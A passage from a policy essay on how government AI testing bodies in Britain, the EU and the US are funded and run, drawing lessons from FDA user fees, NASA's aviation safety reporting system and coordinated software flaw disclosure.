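The AI Security Institute also tests systems after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute recently found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This finding helps in judging how fast dangerous abilities spread, but it measures an ability, which nobody can fix the way a developer can fix bad medical advice.

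In May 2026 the British MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The complaint is only partly fair, because the surge in images began when X added an editing button to a product already in use, and the institute has no power to withdraw a product. A compulsory test before release might also have missed a problem that began with a later change, so Dodds' example supports stronger powers after release at least as well as it supports vetting beforehand.

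Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test models already on the market, order corrections, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, many of whom did not work on testing, and it invited bids worth about €9 million for outside technical help.

### The American centre and the June framework

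The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more support, puts CAISI's share at $10 million of the $55 million that its parent agency, NIST, received for AI work. At $500,000 per specialist, $10 million would pay for 20 people.

Congress may raise the amount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

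The centre works through voluntary agreements. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway objects that the centre concentrates on security risks and describes itself as industry's main contact in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator.

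An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

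The public therefore knows about some restrictions but doesn't know what the tests found. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. If officials found a serious failure, other developers can't check their own models for it unless somebody tells them about it privately.

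### How government testing goes wrong

The American centre shows how quickly politics can weaken a public tester. A director hired in April 2026 lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)). By November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but these wouldn't help outsiders much if the findings stayed secret.

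Britain has a less obvious conflict of interest. In October, the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute, nearly two years' worth of its existing budget. It also promised a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't evaluate its donors' models. But a government that accepts such gifts, and wants the donors to invest in Britain, has some reason to avoid embarrassing them.

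Secrecy is worse when intelligence agencies look for failures, because they can exploit failures as well as fix them. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years so that it could use it for hacking. After thieves published the agency's attack code, criminals used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. By the standard used here, the agency's finding did not count as a safety-relevant discovery until it told Microsoft. A public AI tester needs a rule requiring it to report every serious failure to the developer by a fixed deadline.

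Money and hiring limit even a well-run institute. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An underfunded test could do harm if its reassuring result persuaded others to stop looking for failures. More money would not solve every problem. The institute told the prime minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

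ARI wants the government to examine every leading developer, using a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. It expects the government could keep enough expertise but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. Licensed private verifiers would then take over some of the examinations, while the government continued to do some in every field so that it could check the verifiers' work. ARI would also let officials recall a deployed model in an emergency, but would require a court's approval after 72 hours. Its five risk areas include weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not ordinary medical advice.

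### Taxpayers, AI companies or fees?

| Source of money | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Does not depend on the industry | Competes with hospitals and schools in every budget |
| Tax on AI companies | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | Can grow with the industry | The government may spend the money on something else |
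| User fees | Developers whose models the agency examines | Usually goes straight to the agency | Developers may gain influence over the agency's priorities |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to pay for oversight. The third matters most here, because many proposed rules depend on auditors and technical experts that governments can't currently afford. Companies already know how to pay taxes and governments know how to collect them, so a tax could start sooner than a new regulatory scheme. The US Congress can also pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

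Senate rules limit that shortcut by excluding provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. A reconciliation bill could probably raise $100 million for testing, but not give the testers power to demand access to models. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move taxable activity abroad or pass the cost to people the tax was not meant to burden. They doubt that taxes are a good way to address harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This objection applies to putting a price on those harms, but a government could still spend tax revenue on looking for them.

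There is an economic case for making developers pay part of the cost of public search. If a public institute did all 4.61 units of search in the running example, the developer would do none, and its payoff would rise from 6.7 to 9.9 at taxpayers' expense. A fee of 3.2 would take back that gain and pay for about 70% of the search. Taxpayers would pay for the rest, which is reasonable because the public gets most of the benefit.

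### What drug companies' fees bought

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. A company now pays more than $4 million for each full application that includes clinical data, though some small firms get waivers. The application fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Companies also pay an annual fee for drugs on the market. In recent years, these fees have covered about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and fees of all kinds have made up nearly half of the agency's budget.

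The fees that companies pay the FDA cover its review but not the trials that come before it. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that these trials cost companies much more than the FDA's decision does. Companies run more trials than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse approval. An AI developer that needed approval might likewise pay for a much larger search for failures than its fee would fund.

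Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had roughly halved since 1993. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approval times depended on how many staff the FDA had, not on whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could probably have achieved the same speed by funding the staff with tax revenue.

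The evidence on safety is mixed. The auditors found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. In return for the fees, the FDA had accepted deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, which suggests that reviewers sometimes rushed. FDA staff disputed the study's data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

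The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry every five years, and for the first ten years it could not spend the fees companies paid on monitoring drugs after approval. The industry's influence is easier to see in these terms than in the approvals themselves, and the evidence here does not show that companies bought approvals. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have plenty of money for testing systems before release and little for finding failures after deployment.

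What the fee is charged on matters for the same reason. If an agency examined 15 leading models a year, about the UK institute's average up to the end of 2025, it would have to charge about $6.7 million per model to raise $100 million. Developers might then avoid the fee by calling a new model an update. An annual charge on each widely used model would be harder to avoid and would raise money for as long as people could encounter that model's failures.

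The comparison with drugs also has a deeper problem, which is that AI failures are harder to anticipate. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know where to look, since liver damage, for example, is a common side effect that doctors can measure. For general-purpose AI, it is hard to define even the product under review, let alone list what might go wrong, so reports from users are especially valuable.

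### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA has run it since 1976. The FAA had first tried to collect safety reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA can't punish pilots. At least two of its analysts read each report, and they remove the names before adding it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

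Reporters also get legal protection. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the past five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. As with reports of drug side effects, the total doesn't measure how common a problem is, but one clear report can be enough to warn every airline.

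Copying this for AI would require some changes. A nurse who reports the Swahili advice is describing someone else's product and faces no penalty, so a short form would help her more than immunity. An engineer who accidentally switched off a safety filter is in much the same position as the pilot. Engineers should be protected from dismissal as well as official penalties, because their employers can punish them too. The protection should not shield the company from claims by injured patients, because developers could then report their worst failures to avoid paying for them.

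American proposals so far are modest. One bill that Roll Call describes would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a national advisory committee has recommended reporting of harmful events, modelled on the FDA's system for drug side effects. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on data centres' water or energy could fund a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots. All three would deal mainly with systems already in use, unlike most of the institutes' work.

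### One report for twenty companies

A database helps only the people who read it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, proposes a fuller process in which developers would publish what each model is meant to do, so that a reporter could show where it falls short, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. This would help the pharmacist who spends 100 hours on a report that OpenAI might then reject. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, adds a coordination centre that would pass reports of transferable failures to every affected company.

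Ordinary software has had a centre for reporting security flaws since 1988, when the US government funded one at Carnegie Mellon University after a self-copying program spread across the early internet. The centre contacts the makers of affected products privately and agrees with them on a publication date, so that they can prepare repairs before attackers read about the flaw.

A centre that checked failure reports before forwarding them to companies would save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 reports describe faults that might exist in 20 companies' models, and 150 of the reports are correct. If every company spends an hour on every report, they spend 20,000 hours. If the centre checks the reports first and forwards only the correct ones, it spends 1,000 hours and the companies spend 3,000, for a total of 4,000. Once the centre has confirmed a failure, another company can use the report at almost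 no extra cost. Such reports are a public good, so no single company would pay for the centre's 1,000 hours, because each could free ride on the others.

For the warfarin error, the centre could ask each of the 20 models the nurse's question 100 times. The 2,000 conversations would cost about $3 at the automated rate in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*. Having a Swahili-speaking pharmacist check ten answers from each model would add about $1,000. The centre could then tell each company whose model gave the dangerous advice, including companies that had never tested in Swahili.

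Such a centre needs steady funding. The CVE programme assigns standard identification numbers to publicly known software flaws, and companies around the world depend on those numbers. One agency was paying for most of the work, and in April 2025 the contract for running the programme came within a day of lapsing before the US government extended it. An AI centre would be safer if several governments funded it, or if developers paid an annual fee that they could not withhold after a report they disliked.
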